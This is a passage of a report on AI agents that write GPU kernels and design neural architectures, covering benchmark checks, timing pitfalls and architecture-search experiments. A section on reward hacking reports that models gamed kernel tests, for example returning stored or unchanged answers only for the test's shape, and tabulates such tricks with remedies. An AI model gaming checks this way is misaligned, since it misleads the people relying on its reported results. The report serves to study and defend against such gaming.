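In early 2025, the models tested in *KernelBench* beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the problems on average. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a stricter version of the benchmark, found that GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, counting the best of five attempts made without feedback.

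SOL-ExecBench scores kernels against the hardware limit instead. If the limit is 1 ms, a baseline that takes 10 ms is 9 ms from the limit, and a new kernel that takes 4 ms is 3 ms from it. The new kernel's score is 9 ÷ (3 + 9), or 0.75. Matching the baseline gives 0.5 and reaching the limit gives 1. The score also helps detect cheating, which is probably what has happened when a kernel appears to beat the limit.

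### Comparing outputs within a tolerance

Checking a kernel starts with a reference, a program that people trust to give the right answer and that is usually simple and slow. One method, suggested in the JustGoal prompt, is to write a simple version in 32-bit numbers, measure how much the existing fast kernel's output differs from that version's, and allow the new kernel some multiple of that error. References can also be wrong. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found two official KernelBench references that failed the benchmark's own test against more precise, 64-bit versions of themselves.

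The checker then runs both programs on random inputs and compares each output a of the new kernel with the matching output b of the reference:

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol·|b|

Here atol is a fixed allowance and rtol is an allowance proportional to the size of the answer. KernelBench originally set both to 0.01, so if b is 2, the new kernel may be off by up to 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03.

Tests have to allow small differences in output because correct kernels can round differently. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because the sum is rounded back down to 100 after each 0.4. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and a kernel that divides the work differently adds them in a different order.

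But a fixed allowance can be far too large. One KernelBench problem applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. The outputs in each row add up to one, so they average about 0.0000025, and the allowance of 0.01 is about 4,000 times as large. Du and colleagues point out that a kernel returning all zeros would pass.

Larger inputs help, but very large ones can make a test reject correct kernels. When large positive and negative numbers in a sum mostly cancel, a rounding error that was small relative to the inputs can be large relative to the result. In the example above, subtracting 100 at the end gives 0 in one order and 1 in the other, while the exact answer is 0.8. Du and colleagues rebuilt a published method that tests kernels with extreme random inputs, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times.

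To find out how much the official check misses, researchers planted thousands of small faults in correct kernels and kept the 7,384 that at least one valid input could expose. The check missed 16.9% of them. It missed only 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus changed to a minus, but 27.8% of synchronisation faults, such as one part of a kernel reading data before another part has finished writing it. It missed 78.6% of precision faults, such as adding in 16-bit numbers. These misses matter most because lowering precision is also an easy way to make a kernel faster, and Kimi disclosed shortcuts of this kind in its own test of K3. Just two well-chosen inputs per problem caught 98.0% of the faults, and 94.8% of faults that weren't used to choose the inputs.

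Rounding can have larger effects inside a whole model. In each layer, the language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next sends every token to 10 of 512 small subnetworks called experts. Yao and He (2026), in *FlashNext-RL*, generated text with one implementation of this model and trained it with another. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two implementations often picked different experts for the same token, and these differences explained about 96% of the mismatch between them. They solved this by recording the experts chosen during generation and using the same ones in training. Testing each kernel separately against a tolerance would not reveal the problem, because a difference well within that tolerance can swap the tenth-ranked expert for the eleventh.

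### Sizes and values outside the test

Kernels process data in blocks. If every test input is an exact multiple of the block size, the code that handles a partial block never runs, so the tests miss any fault in it. Du and colleagues found that the official KernelBench inputs missed 22.9% of such boundary faults.

At Amazon, software reran nearly every new best kernel on extreme values and on sizes that the benchmark doesn't include. One kernel with a speed-up of 5.73 passed all the official tests but failed on the extra sizes, because its rounding error grew with the length of its sums. Repairing it cut the speed-up to 4.17. Another kernel handled every size, but extreme inputs produced numbers too large for its 16-bit format. Dropping it reduced the speed-up from 1.62 to about 0.48. Strict testing did not always lower the final speed-up, since the search continued from the repaired kernel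 and reached 15.20.

Short inputs can leave an entire stage of a sparse-attention operator untested. In DeepSeek's version, a component called the indexer scores the earlier tokens and keeps the 2,048 with the highest scores for the attention step. If the text has 2,048 tokens or fewer, it keeps them all, whatever the scores, so Luo and colleagues' kernel legitimately skips the scoring. But 69 of the 128 test cases in the contest they entered were that short. Those ran up to 5,366 times as fast as the plain PyTorch version, while the longer cases ran at most 756 times as fast. The headline speed-up of 1,101 therefore combines cases where the kernel scores tokens with cases where it doesn't.

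Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has the same threshold. Yao and He explain that its indexer selects up to 512 blocks of 4 keys, or 2,048 keys in total. A disagreement between two versions of the indexer can therefore change the attention's output only on texts longer than 2,048 tokens. On a text of 1,000 tokens, even an indexer that produced random scores would pass. At 4,000 tokens, the indexer has to leave out about half of the text, so the same fault would show up immediately. Yao and He train on texts of up to 131,072 tokens, and tests on short inputs would cover hardly any of that range.

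### The backward pass

Running a trained model requires only the forward pass, which turns inputs into outputs. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each number would change the model's error. The optimiser uses these rates of change, called gradients, to adjust the weights. The backward pass has its own kernels, so a correct forward kernel does not guarantee that training will work. For example, ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so its gradient is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. A backward kernel that always returned 1 would pass any test that used only positive inputs, but it would produce wrong gradients in training whenever an input was negative.

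PyTorch can automatically derive the correct gradients from the reference, and the checker compares the kernel's gradients with them in the same way as it compares outputs. KernelBench tests only the forward pass. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, tested both the forward and backward passes and found that speed-ups were harder to get in the backward pass.

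Precision needs particular attention because the usual margin over an expert's kernel is a few per cent, and a change in precision can easily account for all of it. One JustGoal kernel for the backward pass of attention took 1,321 microseconds, against 1,676 for FlashAttention-4. Unlike FlashAttention-4, it adds up one of the gradients in 16-bit numbers, though its errors were only 20–33% of the official allowance. In tests of ForgeKernel's components, one variant gained 16.2% on a similar task, compared with 0.6% for the full system. That variant had also lowered its internal precision, which Chen and colleagues flag in their results.

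### Timing and the baseline

The main processor adds a kernel to the GPU's queue and moves on without waiting for it to run, so a timer stopped at that point measures only how long queuing took. Timing code has to wait until the GPU has finished, which is called synchronising, or use time stamps that the GPU records itself. The first few runs are often slow while the chip raises its clock speed and fills its caches, so testers discard them as warm-up. Later runs on the same data can be unrealistically fast because the data is still in the cache. Qu and colleagues run each kernel 10 times as warm-up and 50 times for the measurement. They empty the cache and copy the inputs before every run, and let nothing else use the GPU.

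Even so, the reported speed-up for the same kernels can vary widely with the hardware and the baseline. On 10 November, Amazon's kernels ran 11.2 times as fast as code from PyTorch's automatic compiler when timed on Amazon's own machines, but their speed-up by the benchmark's standards was 4.47. Amazon's GPUs ran at a higher clock speed than the benchmark's, which accounts for a factor of about 1.19, and the compiler's code took about 2.11 times as long to run as the official baseline. Multiplying 4.47 by both factors gives 11.2.

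Zhang and colleagues found that KernelBench had a weak baseline. On recent Nvidia chips, one line of code lets PyTorch run 32-bit matrix multiplications in TF32, a slightly less precise format that uses the chip's specialized matrix units, called tensor cores. KernelBench left this setting off, so a kernel could appear to be a major improvement just by turning it on. With TF32 on in the baseline and a wider set of hidden test inputs, GPT-5.5's average speed-up dropped from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. On problems that chain several operators, the new baseline lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs lowered it further to 0.85.

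This is consistent with the results from Amazon and ModelBest, because GPT-5.5 wrote each kernel without running it, while the agents measured and revised theirs many times. The model also beat a fair baseline in some conditions. With 16-bit numbers, where PyTorch uses tensor cores by default, it reached a speed-up of 1.63 on the problems that chain operators.

### From one kernel to a training run

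Kernels that pass a correctness check separately can fail it when combined. *FastKernels* (2026) tested agents on three levels of kernels, with the higher levels calling the lower ones. At the top level, 71 kernels were correct and at least as fast as the production code, but 26 of them failed the correctness check when the kernels beneath them were also AI-written. One possible reason is that errors accumulate, since each kernel may use up part of the error the check allows. Agents ended up with 80 successful top-level kernels when they wrote the higher levels on top of finished lower ones, compared with 45 when they wrote all the levels separately and combined them afterwards.

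The most demanding check is to train a model with the new kernels and compare its loss curve, which plots prediction error over the course of training, with that of a model trained with the old ones. Both runs must start from the same weights and use the same data in the same order. The curves still won't match exactly, because rounding differences grow over thousands of steps. A sensible standard for the acceptable gap is the one between two runs of the old code that differ only in rounding. If the new curve drifts steadily away or suddenly jumps, a kernel probably has a fault that the smaller tests missed. FlashAttention passed this kind of check when GPT-2 models trained with it reached the same perplexity as models trained with ordinary attention.

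*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports stable training at a much larger scale. An AI agent tuned some of the kernels used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The share of the chips' arithmetic capacity that went into useful work rose from 11.67% to 34.22%. Part of that gain came from dividing the work better between chips, so the agent wasn't responsible for all of it.

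### Reward hacking and its remedies

The best-known failure of these checks involved the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in February 2025. The system searched for faster kernels by repeatedly changing and selecting code. On 20 February, a post on X reported that one 100-fold speed-up came from hacking the evaluation script. Qu and colleagues describe the flaw as reused reference memory. A test of this kind computes the right answer with the reference and then releases the memory that holds it. The new kernel's output buffer can then occupy the same memory, which still holds the right answer. A kernel that computes nothing can therefore pass, because the checker compares the reference's answer with itself.

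Sakana's researchers later built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench (Lange et al.). It runs each kernel with several input sizes and starting weights, tests both the forward and backward passes, times kernels in more than one way and takes its tasks from realistic networks. On the older KernelBench, their newer system's average speed-up fell from 3.13x to 1.49x after they removed the problems with exploitable flaws. Some of the discarded kernels had shown fake speed-ups of 50x to 120x. On robust-kbench, the best forward-pass kernels were about 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

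Researchers can still use the original archive of about 30,000 kernels, with some care. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used it for a comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, reviewers started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

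Each known trick depends on a particular flaw in the test, and most have a simple remedy:

| Flaw in the test | What the kernel does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer is still in memory | Returns that memory without computing anything | Overwrite the output memory before each run |
| All test inputs are positive | Returns the input unchanged as its "ReLU" | Add negative, very large and very small values |
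| Every timed run uses the same input memory | Stores its first answer and returns it again | Copy the inputs to new memory before each run |
| The reference or a library is within reach | Hands the whole job over to it | Detect and reject such calls |
| The kernel can time itself during the test | Tries several variants and keeps the fastest | Fix the choice for each input size in advance |

The ReLU kernel's 374-fold speed-up was fake. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had written the kernel to return the input unchanged when it had exactly the test's shape, and to compute ReLU properly for any other shape. Testing more shapes is generally good practice, but it would not have exposed the fake, which showed up only when the kernel was tested on new values in the original shape.

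Luo and colleagues discovered the stored answers when their agents reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times. The agents could read the test code and had found that it reused its input memory. Hiding the test or the details of its inputs helps prevent such hacks. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch under the stricter rules. They checked the flagged cases by hand and confirmed four hacks. All four disappeared when the models that wrote the kernels wrote new ones without seeing the test inputs.

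Self-timing is less clearly cheating, since ordinary software often times several variants and picks the fastest. Qu and colleagues banned it anyway. Removing it from one of their leading kernels reduced the kernel's speed by 6%, but further search soon recovered the loss.

Cheating is common enough that a benchmark has to plan for it. Nvidia rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, in its own agents' runs on SOL-ExecBench. Reading the code to catch cheating is impractical when kernels are long, and Amazon's have a median length of about 7,000 lines. The checking software can also have bugs. For a while, Amazon's scorer accepted evaluations that had skipped some of the tests, and several of the best results dropped when the team corrected it.

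### What formal equivalence checking can prove

All of these checks use a limited number of inputs. Formal equivalence checking is meant to prove that two programs give the same output for every possible input. The checker treats the inputs as symbols, derives a formula for each program's output, and uses a solver to determine whether any values could make the two formulas differ. For the fake ReLU kernel, the solver would find an input of the test's shape that contains a negative number, even if nobody had thought of testing one.

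The first difficulty with kernels is deciding what "agree" means. A proof about real numbers accepts a sum in any order, as it should, because (x + y) + z equals x + (y + z) in ordinary algebra. But such a proof ignores rounding, so it also accepts a kernel that adds everything in 16-bit numbers, and precision faults are the ones that KernelBench's test misses most often. A proof about the machine's exact arithmetic is too strict, because it rejects kernels that merely reorder a sum. A third approach is to prove an upper limit on the rounding error for inputs within a stated range. This is closest to what engineers want, but the limit has to cover the worst case and can be much larger than the errors that occur in practice.

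A proof that a method is correct, such as the one for FlashAttention, does not show that the code is correct. A programmer or an AI system can still make a mistake when turning the method into a kernel.

Qu and colleagues write of their own system, "Correctness is tested, not proved". Before their run, they looked for a formal tool that could prove it and decided against every one they found. The best covered about 16% of the problems, or fewer than 40 of the 235. None could model the asynchronous tensor-core instructions on Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200. With these instructions, a kernel starts a matrix multiplication, does other work in the meantime, and waits at a barrier before it uses the result. If it reads the result too early, the numbers may be wrong only now and then. To rule out this error, a checker needs exact rules for what each instruction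 guarantees and when. About 77% of Amazon's final kernels contain these instructions, so the fastest kernels are mostly ones that formal tools can't yet handle.

Better tools could change that, and a proof would then replace much of the testing. The proof would still rely on the reference being correct, so any error in the reference would also be in every kernel proved equal to it. Engineers would also still have to measure the speed-up on a real chip, because an equivalence proof covers only what a kernel computes.

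## Experiments in which agents design new architectures

Nearly every experiment uses the same loop, because the only way to judge a new architecture is to train a network with it. The agent proposes a design, usually as code. Ordinary software trains a small network with that design and scores it on data kept out of training. The system then keeps the design as a starting point or discards it. The agent sees the score and any error messages before proposing another design.

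The loop is practical only because the networks are small. People choose the small network, the short training run and the score, and hope that designs that score well will also work well at full size. The experiments differ mainly in how much else people decide in advance.

### ASI-Arch

The ASI-Arch experiment, first published in July 2025, drew wide attention to this loop. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had agents look for improvements to DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that corrects a fixed-size table after each token. Kimi Delta Attention does this too, but also lets old entries fade. One agent wrote each design and its code, another trained it and fixed crashes, and a third compared the result with those of related designs. The team had condensed about 100 papers on linear attention into about 150 notes, and the system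 gave the designing agent the three most relevant each time.

Each design received a score with three equal parts:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(loss gain) + σ(benchmark gain) + judge's mark]

The first two parts measure the improvement over DeltaNet in prediction error and in test accuracy. The function σ is S-shaped, so a very large gain counts for little more than a large one. The third part is a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance. After about 900 experiments the first two parts had begun to level off, so the language model's rating had more influence on the rest of the search.

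A network that can see later tokens will get an excellent score by copying the answer. ASI-Arch therefore threw out any design whose training error fell more than 10% below DeltaNet's, although this would also exclude a real improvement of that size. For the larger networks, the software changed the later tokens of a text and checked that the network's internal values for earlier tokens stayed the same.

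The search ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million parameters (weights), each taking between five and six GPU hours on average. About three-quarters of the designs (1,350) beat DeltaNet and passed the filters, so DeltaNet is not a demanding baseline, at least at that size. The team trained about 150 of the designs again at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art (106 in the first version of the paper). It then trained five of them at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of text. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU hours.

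PathGateFusionNet is one of the five finalists the agents produced. DeltaNet has one route from a layer's input to its output, while PathGateFusionNet has several, and a small learned router sets each route's weight for each token. The router first divides the output between a copy of the input and information from the surrounding text. It then divides the second share among nearby text, more distant text and DeltaNet's table. Suppose the copy has a value of 10 and the other three routes have values of 4, 8 and 6. If the router gives 20% to the copy and splits the other 80% so that the first of the three gets half and the others a quarter each, the result is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (2 + 2 + 1.5), or 6.4. The real layer also adds a further shortcut and a gate on each head's output. The other four finalists also combine several routes and differ mainly in how they weight them.

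The best finalist averaged 52.01% on 14 accuracy tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a human design that also uses a fixed-size memory. The claim that the agents' gain was nearly three times Mamba2's is based on improvements over DeltaNet of 0.97 and 0.34 percentage points. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the eight tests that had guided the search, but by 0.29 on the six new tests, so some of the gain probably came from fitting the tests used in the search.

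In the team's own measurements, the finalists also processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second in training than DeltaNet and used at least 42% more memory. DeltaNet could train on 18 to 22 billion tokens in the time a finalist needs for 15 billion, so it would have trained on more data in a comparison at equal training time.

The first version of the paper, titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, presented the system as artificial superintelligence for AI research. Critics found this absurdly boastful. Some suspected that the winning designs had scored well by chance, and others asked whether thousands of rounds of selection had overfitted the designs to the tests. The paper also reported a "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of successful designs rose in a nearly straight line with the number of experiments. The line shows that the search had not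 run out of designs that pass the test, but a constant success rate would produce the same line, so it is not evidence that the system got better at finding them.

The revised abstract drops both claims, and the revised paper adds checks. The team ran a shorter search twice with a newer model, and the best scores were 2.52 and 2.43. When GPT-5.5, rather than people, compiled the notes on the literature, the best score was 2.55, so the human reading list doesn't seem to have been essential. The rest of the human-built pipeline mattered more. With the same language model and 120 attempts each, 37.4% of ASI-Arch's attempts gave a usable result, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program for evolving code.

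Xu and colleagues also asked a language model to trace where the ideas came from. It attributed 51.7% of them to the literature and 38.2% to the system's earlier experiments, and classed the other 10.1% as original. Among the 105 successful designs, it classed only 6.6% of the ideas as original. Some of what the system learned applies to other kinds of network. When it rewrote three of these using rules drawn from its best designs, the selected variants gained 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points.

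### AIRA-Compose: choosing the order of the layers

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, May 2026), a larger study by Meta researchers, describes two experiments. In AIRA-Compose, agents arranged ready-made layers, and in AIRA-Design they wrote the operators themselves.

AIRA-Compose builds on *Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Meta system that did not use agents. A transformer normally alternates attention layers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. *Composer* searched for better orders. There are more than four billion ways to order 32 layers of two types, so it used Bayesian optimisation, which predicts the scores of untried designs from those already tried. The search favoured networks with about one attention layer for every two MLPs. These networks beat Meta's Llama 3.2 by 2% to 2.1% on average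 in accuracy on tasks such as answering questions, and trained 1.25 times as fast.

In AIRA-Compose, language-model agents replace the optimiser. *An AI Agent Swapped In Focal Loss* (2026), an AI-generated podcast about the paper, describes the set-up in more detail, though a summary written by a model may contain mistakes. Each agent fills 16 places with attention layers or MLPs, which allows 65,536 arrangements. A second version adds Mamba layers, which come from the same family as Mamba2, and allows about 43 million. The agent submits a list instead of code, so it can't fail because of a bug, but it also can't invent a new kind of layer.

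*An AI Agent Swapped In Focal Loss* describes eleven agents that each combined a language model with a search procedure and had 24 hours to test networks with a few million parameters. The agents repeated this ten times and tried about 2,300 different arrangements in all. They named their designs (one was "Periodic Attention Anchors with Mamba-Duo Segments"), gave reasons for them, and noted which ideas had failed.

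Human-written software then turned the results into large networks. For this step, Composer takes the best small designs and picks the most common layer type at each position, which can produce a network that nobody proposed. If the three best designs are attention-attention-MLP, attention-MLP-attention and MLP-attention-attention, the result is attention-attention-attention. AIRA-Compose also groups its best designs to find the dominant pattern, so its final architectures depend partly on a rule written by people.

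In the last step, Composer makes the small pattern deeper by stacking, which repeats the whole pattern, or by stretching, which lengthens each run of identical layers. If the pattern is attention-MLP-MLP, stacking two copies gives attention-MLP-MLP-attention-MLP-MLP. Stretching it to the same depth gives two attention layers followed by four MLPs. Acun and colleagues had found that the choice of test for the small networks matters a great deal. When they shrank both the model and the ordinary training text, the winning design was barely better than Llama 3.2 at full size. Short artificial puzzles in which the network manipulates tokens predicted the large-scale results better.

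### How much the agents added

The procedure produced 14 architectures, which Pepe and colleagues scaled to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. AIRAformers use only attention and MLPs, while AIRAhybrids also use Mamba. At 1 billion parameters, these beat both Llama 3.2 and the designs Composer found. AIRAformer-D improved downstream accuracy over Llama 3.2 by 2.4%, and AIRAhybrid-D improved it by 3.8%. *An AI Agent Swapped In Focal Loss* reports a prediction error of about 2.72 for AIRAhybrid-D and 2.82 for Llama 3.2 after both had trained on 37.5 billion tokens.

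Composer's gain of 2% to 2.1% suggests that a conventional optimiser had already achieved most of AIRAformer-D's improvement, if the figures are roughly comparable. The two projects' tests may differ in detail. AIRAhybrid-D gained more, but it could also use Mamba layers. People supplied those layers and had already combined them with attention in models such as Nvidia's Nemotron-2.

Differences in computation also complicate the comparison. The 1-billion-parameter models all trained on the same number of tokens, but AIRAformer-D contains many attention layers, which need more arithmetic per token. According to the podcast, designs with a more even mix of layer types did better when every model was instead given the same amount of computation.

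For that second kind of comparison, Pepe and colleagues report that AIRAformer-C "scales" 54% faster than Llama 3.2 and 71% faster than Composer's best transformer. They also report that AIRAhybrid-C scales 23% faster than a version of Nemotron-2 that Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)* describes as modified, and 37% faster than Composer's best hybrid. The team trained each architecture at three sizes under five computing budgets, found the best size for each budget, and drew a line through those points. The percentages compare the slopes of these lines. With a 54% steeper slope, if ten times the computing lowers Llama's error by 0.10, it lowers AIRAformer-C's by about 0.154.

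The figure of 1.54 is not a compute-equivalent gain, because the benefit of a steeper line depends on how far the trend continues. The benefit is small near the point where the two lines cross and large far beyond it. The largest networks had 3 billion parameters, about a thousandth of Kimi K3's size. According to the podcast, the comparison that put AIRAhybrid-D first used a single training run for each design, so chance may explain part of its lead.

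### AIRA-Design: writing new attention mechanisms

In the second experiment, 20 agents had to write working code. One set of tasks came from Long Range Arena, a benchmark for networks that process long sequences. The best agent-written attention mechanisms fell short of the best human results but came within 2.3% on matching documents and 2.6% on classifying text. These are good results for code that an agent wrote from scratch.

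The designs also used ideas that had been published years earlier. Some approximate the softmax as linear attention does, some restrict attention to a window of nearby tokens, and some add convolutions (small filters that slide along the text). *An AI Agent Swapped In Focal Loss* quotes the researchers' own assessment that the designs "largely recombine and adapt ideas from prior work".

Language models needed feedback to produce valid submissions. Eight models each made 20 single attempts at each of six tasks, without a chance to see an error message and try again, and none of the 960 attempts produced a valid submission. Agents that could run and repair their code did far better. They used a search procedure that people had designed, with set operations for drafting, debugging, improving and analysing code. Extra freedom didn't necessarily help them. When agents could also tune the training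 settings on Long Range Arena, seven of the 12 did worse. A larger search space contains better designs, but it also gives an agent with a fixed budget more ways to waste its attempts.

### Dividing the search between a model and an algorithm

In Composer, an algorithm did the whole search, while in ASI-Arch, language models did most of it. Three experiments from 2026 divided the work differently, mostly on image classifiers and other small networks.

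AgentNAS, published in July by Jeong and colleagues, uses a language model to design architecture components and a conventional algorithm to choose among them. The model first proposes and tests up to 160 architectures. It then divides the best one into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. Six slots with four alternatives each would give 4,096 combinations. The algorithm, called regularised evolution, keeps a pool of combinations. It repeatedly copies a good one, changes it slightly, trains the result and removes the oldest from the pool. It can make up to 160 attempts.

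The slots have to be fairly large. In an early trial, the team made a slot for every operation, which produced about 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to search. In the final version, most slots hold a complete block of layers, so the model still determines the overall shape and the algorithm tests how the blocks work together.

AgentNAS beat the published results on 11 of 17 tasks, including some results from networks that experts had designed for the task. On 10 of those 11, the language model's first design was enough on its own. The algorithm made the largest difference on a task with images projected onto a sphere, where it replaced the later blocks, added a few small operations to the early ones, and cut the error from 45.08% to 38.71%. On two tasks it didn't improve the design. In further tests on six of the tasks, the language model's designs improved quickly and then stopped improving,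 and switching to the algorithm at that point improved them further.

On seven of the tasks, the model could look at the data but had no description of what it represented. It identified the subject of only one, predicting the results of chess games. AgentNAS had the lowest average error across these seven tasks, although the best of six older search methods had lower error on four of them. These results are useful evidence that the model did more than recall a published network for a well-known problem.

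In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (April 2026), Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues leave fewer decisions to the model. They argue that language models propose a narrow set of patterns from their training data, so a search that follows the models' suggestions will keep returning to familiar designs. Their system, LLMasTool, collects building blocks from existing code and represents a network as a tree of nested parts. An algorithm chooses the kind of edit, such as swapping or inserting a block, and where to consider making it. The language model fills in the remaining details.

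The algorithm counts how often each kind of edit has helped. To choose the next one, it draws a random guess at each kind's success rate, using the counts to set the likely range, and picks the kind with the highest guess. An edit that has worked three times out of four will usually beat one that has worked once out of four, but the second still gets an occasional chance in case its early results were bad luck. The algorithm uses the same method to decide whether to ask the model for its usual preference, ask it to go against that preference, or leave it almost no choice.

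LLMasTool improved accuracy over earlier methods by 0.69, 1.83 and 2.68 points on three datasets of small images. On the first, older algorithms had already reached 94.36%, and the best network in the fixed collection they searched scores 94.37%. Better searching could have gained them at most 0.01 points. Much of LLMasTool's advantage must therefore come from searching outside that collection. The system also found better architectures when it relied less on the language model, which supports the argument more directly.

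Other results also show that models favour familiar parts. ASI-Arch's best designs used mostly gates and convolutions, and AIRA-Design's agents recombined published methods. But in ASI-Arch the successful designs were more conventional than the failures, so the habit may have helped. Gates and convolutions are common because they often work. LLMasTool also takes its blocks from code that people wrote, so it finds unusual combinations of known parts rather than new operators. The models' narrowness would be a serious limitation if a much better operator existed outside the familiar range, but none of these experiments has shown that one does.

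*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, September 2026) gave the model still more freedom. The system starts without an initial design or a list of options to choose from. People set the task, the data, the form of the inputs and outputs, the training procedure and the scoring method. One agent proposes a network and another writes the code. The system records each new design in a tree, as a child of the one it modifies.

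The difficult decision is which branch to extend. EvoTreeNAD scores each branch by averaging only the top fraction of its designs, because the search keeps its successes and testing a failure only takes time. Suppose that the designs in one branch scored 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and those in another scored 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The second branch has the higher overall average and the single best design, but half of the first branch's designs are very good. With a fraction of one half, the first branch scores 0.8 and the second 0.7. Yu and colleagues found that this rule did better on CIFAR-10 than averaging the whole branch, always continuing from the best new design, or asking the model for designs directly.

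EvoTreeNAD's final networks misclassified 2.05% of the images in CIFAR-10, compared with the 3.65% that Zoph and Le reported in 2016. On the harder CIFAR-100, they misclassified 15.09%, compared with 15.50% for AgentNAS. Training methods differ between these projects and have improved since 2016, so the gaps in error don't reflect the architectures alone. EvoTreeNAD also includes the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) in the design when the model defines it. Under this report's definitions, the loss is part of the training recipe, and some of EvoTreeNAD's gain may come from it.

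### Changes to a small training script

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published another popular experiment, autoresearch, in March 2026. The agent may change almost anything about how a small language model is trained, but not the data or the evaluation. It edits the training script it is given, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU and keeps the edit if the score improves. The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

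Karpathy also ran such a loop on nanochat, his larger project for training a small chatbot. AINews' *Autoresearch* (2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. The improvements added up, and they still worked when he deepened the network from 12 layers to 24. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a 1.12-fold speed-up.

One of AIRA's agents, running on Claude Opus 4.5, reached 0.968 bits per byte on the five-minute task and beat the best published score at the time. Sorting the changes described for these two runs shows how few of them concern the architecture:

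| Run | Architecture | Optimiser | Objective and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's nanochat run | A scaling factor for a normalisation step; adjustments to attention | The numbers that control how long AdamW, a common optimiser, remembers past gradients | Starting weights; missing regularisation (limits that discourage overfitting) |
| AIRA's best agent | More layers | None described | A different loss; higher learning rates; a longer final phase in which the learning rate falls |

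Even the changes listed under architecture are adjustments to an ordinary transformer. AINews notes that the loop can produce such gains without novel research, and several of the changes appear to fix things the script's author had left untuned. Such fixes are valuable, and an agent that tests 700 changes will find more of them than a person who tests 30.

The new loss accounts for most of AIRA's result. According to *An AI Agent Swapped In Focal Loss*, the unmodified script scored about 1.01, and this one change lowered the score by about 0.036. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is 1 bit when the model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, and about 3.3 bits when it gives 10%. Focal loss, which comes from object detection in images, multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves. In its common form, it reduces those two values to 0.25 and 2.7, so training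 concentrates on the tokens that the model predicts poorly.

So large an improvement from focal loss is surprising, because bits per byte is calculated from cross-entropy, and training on cross-entropy directly is the natural way to lower it. Focal loss is also always smaller than cross-entropy. If the scoring step used the new loss from the edited script, the score would fall even if the predictions were no better. The ban on editing the evaluation prevents this only if the evaluation calculates cross-entropy itself. Scoring the trained model again with separate code would show whether this had happened.

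The agent found focal loss in a collection of 41 papers and 14 code repositories it had access to, instead of inventing the idea. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 did worse on average with this kind of access, although the best single run had it.

The start-up Recursive published stronger results in June. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that runs many lines of research in parallel and uses the results of each experiment to choose the next. On the autoresearch task it reached 0.9109, compared with 0.9372 for the best result from the project's online community, as BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* reports. Starting instead from a plain transformer with the AdamW optimiser, it went from 1.059 to 0.9344, which also beat the community's best. The second result is the more impressive one, because the system couldn't simply build on a script that many people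 had already tuned. (A faster GPU does more training in the same time, so these scores may not be comparable with AIRA's.)

These totals combine changes to the architecture, the optimiser and the settings, so they don't show how much the architecture contributed. One of Recursive's other two benchmarks measures how fast a small model can train to a set quality, which again mixes all three. The other measures how fast a kernel runs, without allowing changes to the architecture. In the summary of his talk *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Recursive's founder, Richard Socher (2026), draws a related distinction between research systems that really improve themselves and short optimisation runs of the autoresearch kind.

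### No known use in a frontier model

No released frontier model is publicly known to use an architecture that an AI agent designed. Older forms of automated search have been used in production. Acun and colleagues note that Nvidia's Nemotron family used a search framework that removes and replaces blocks in already trained models, but a conventional algorithm does the searching.

Part of the explanation is that testing a design at full size takes a lot of compute. Yandex trained each candidate design for its own model on 2 trillion tokens, about 53 times as much text as AIRA used for its 1-billion-parameter models and 133 times as much as ASI-Arch used for its finalists. A developer would also need fast kernels for any new operator, and ASI-Arch's finalists ran slower than DeltaNet in the team's tests. Agents that write kernels could reduce that work.

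The lack of public examples is weaker evidence about the companies with the strongest models. They no longer publish their architectures in detail, so one of them could be using an agent's design without outsiders knowing. Other developers can try the published designs. Xu and colleagues have released all 105 of theirs and the code used to find them, but Scripps AI Enablement lists AIRA's code as not released.

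## How to tell whether an architecture result is real

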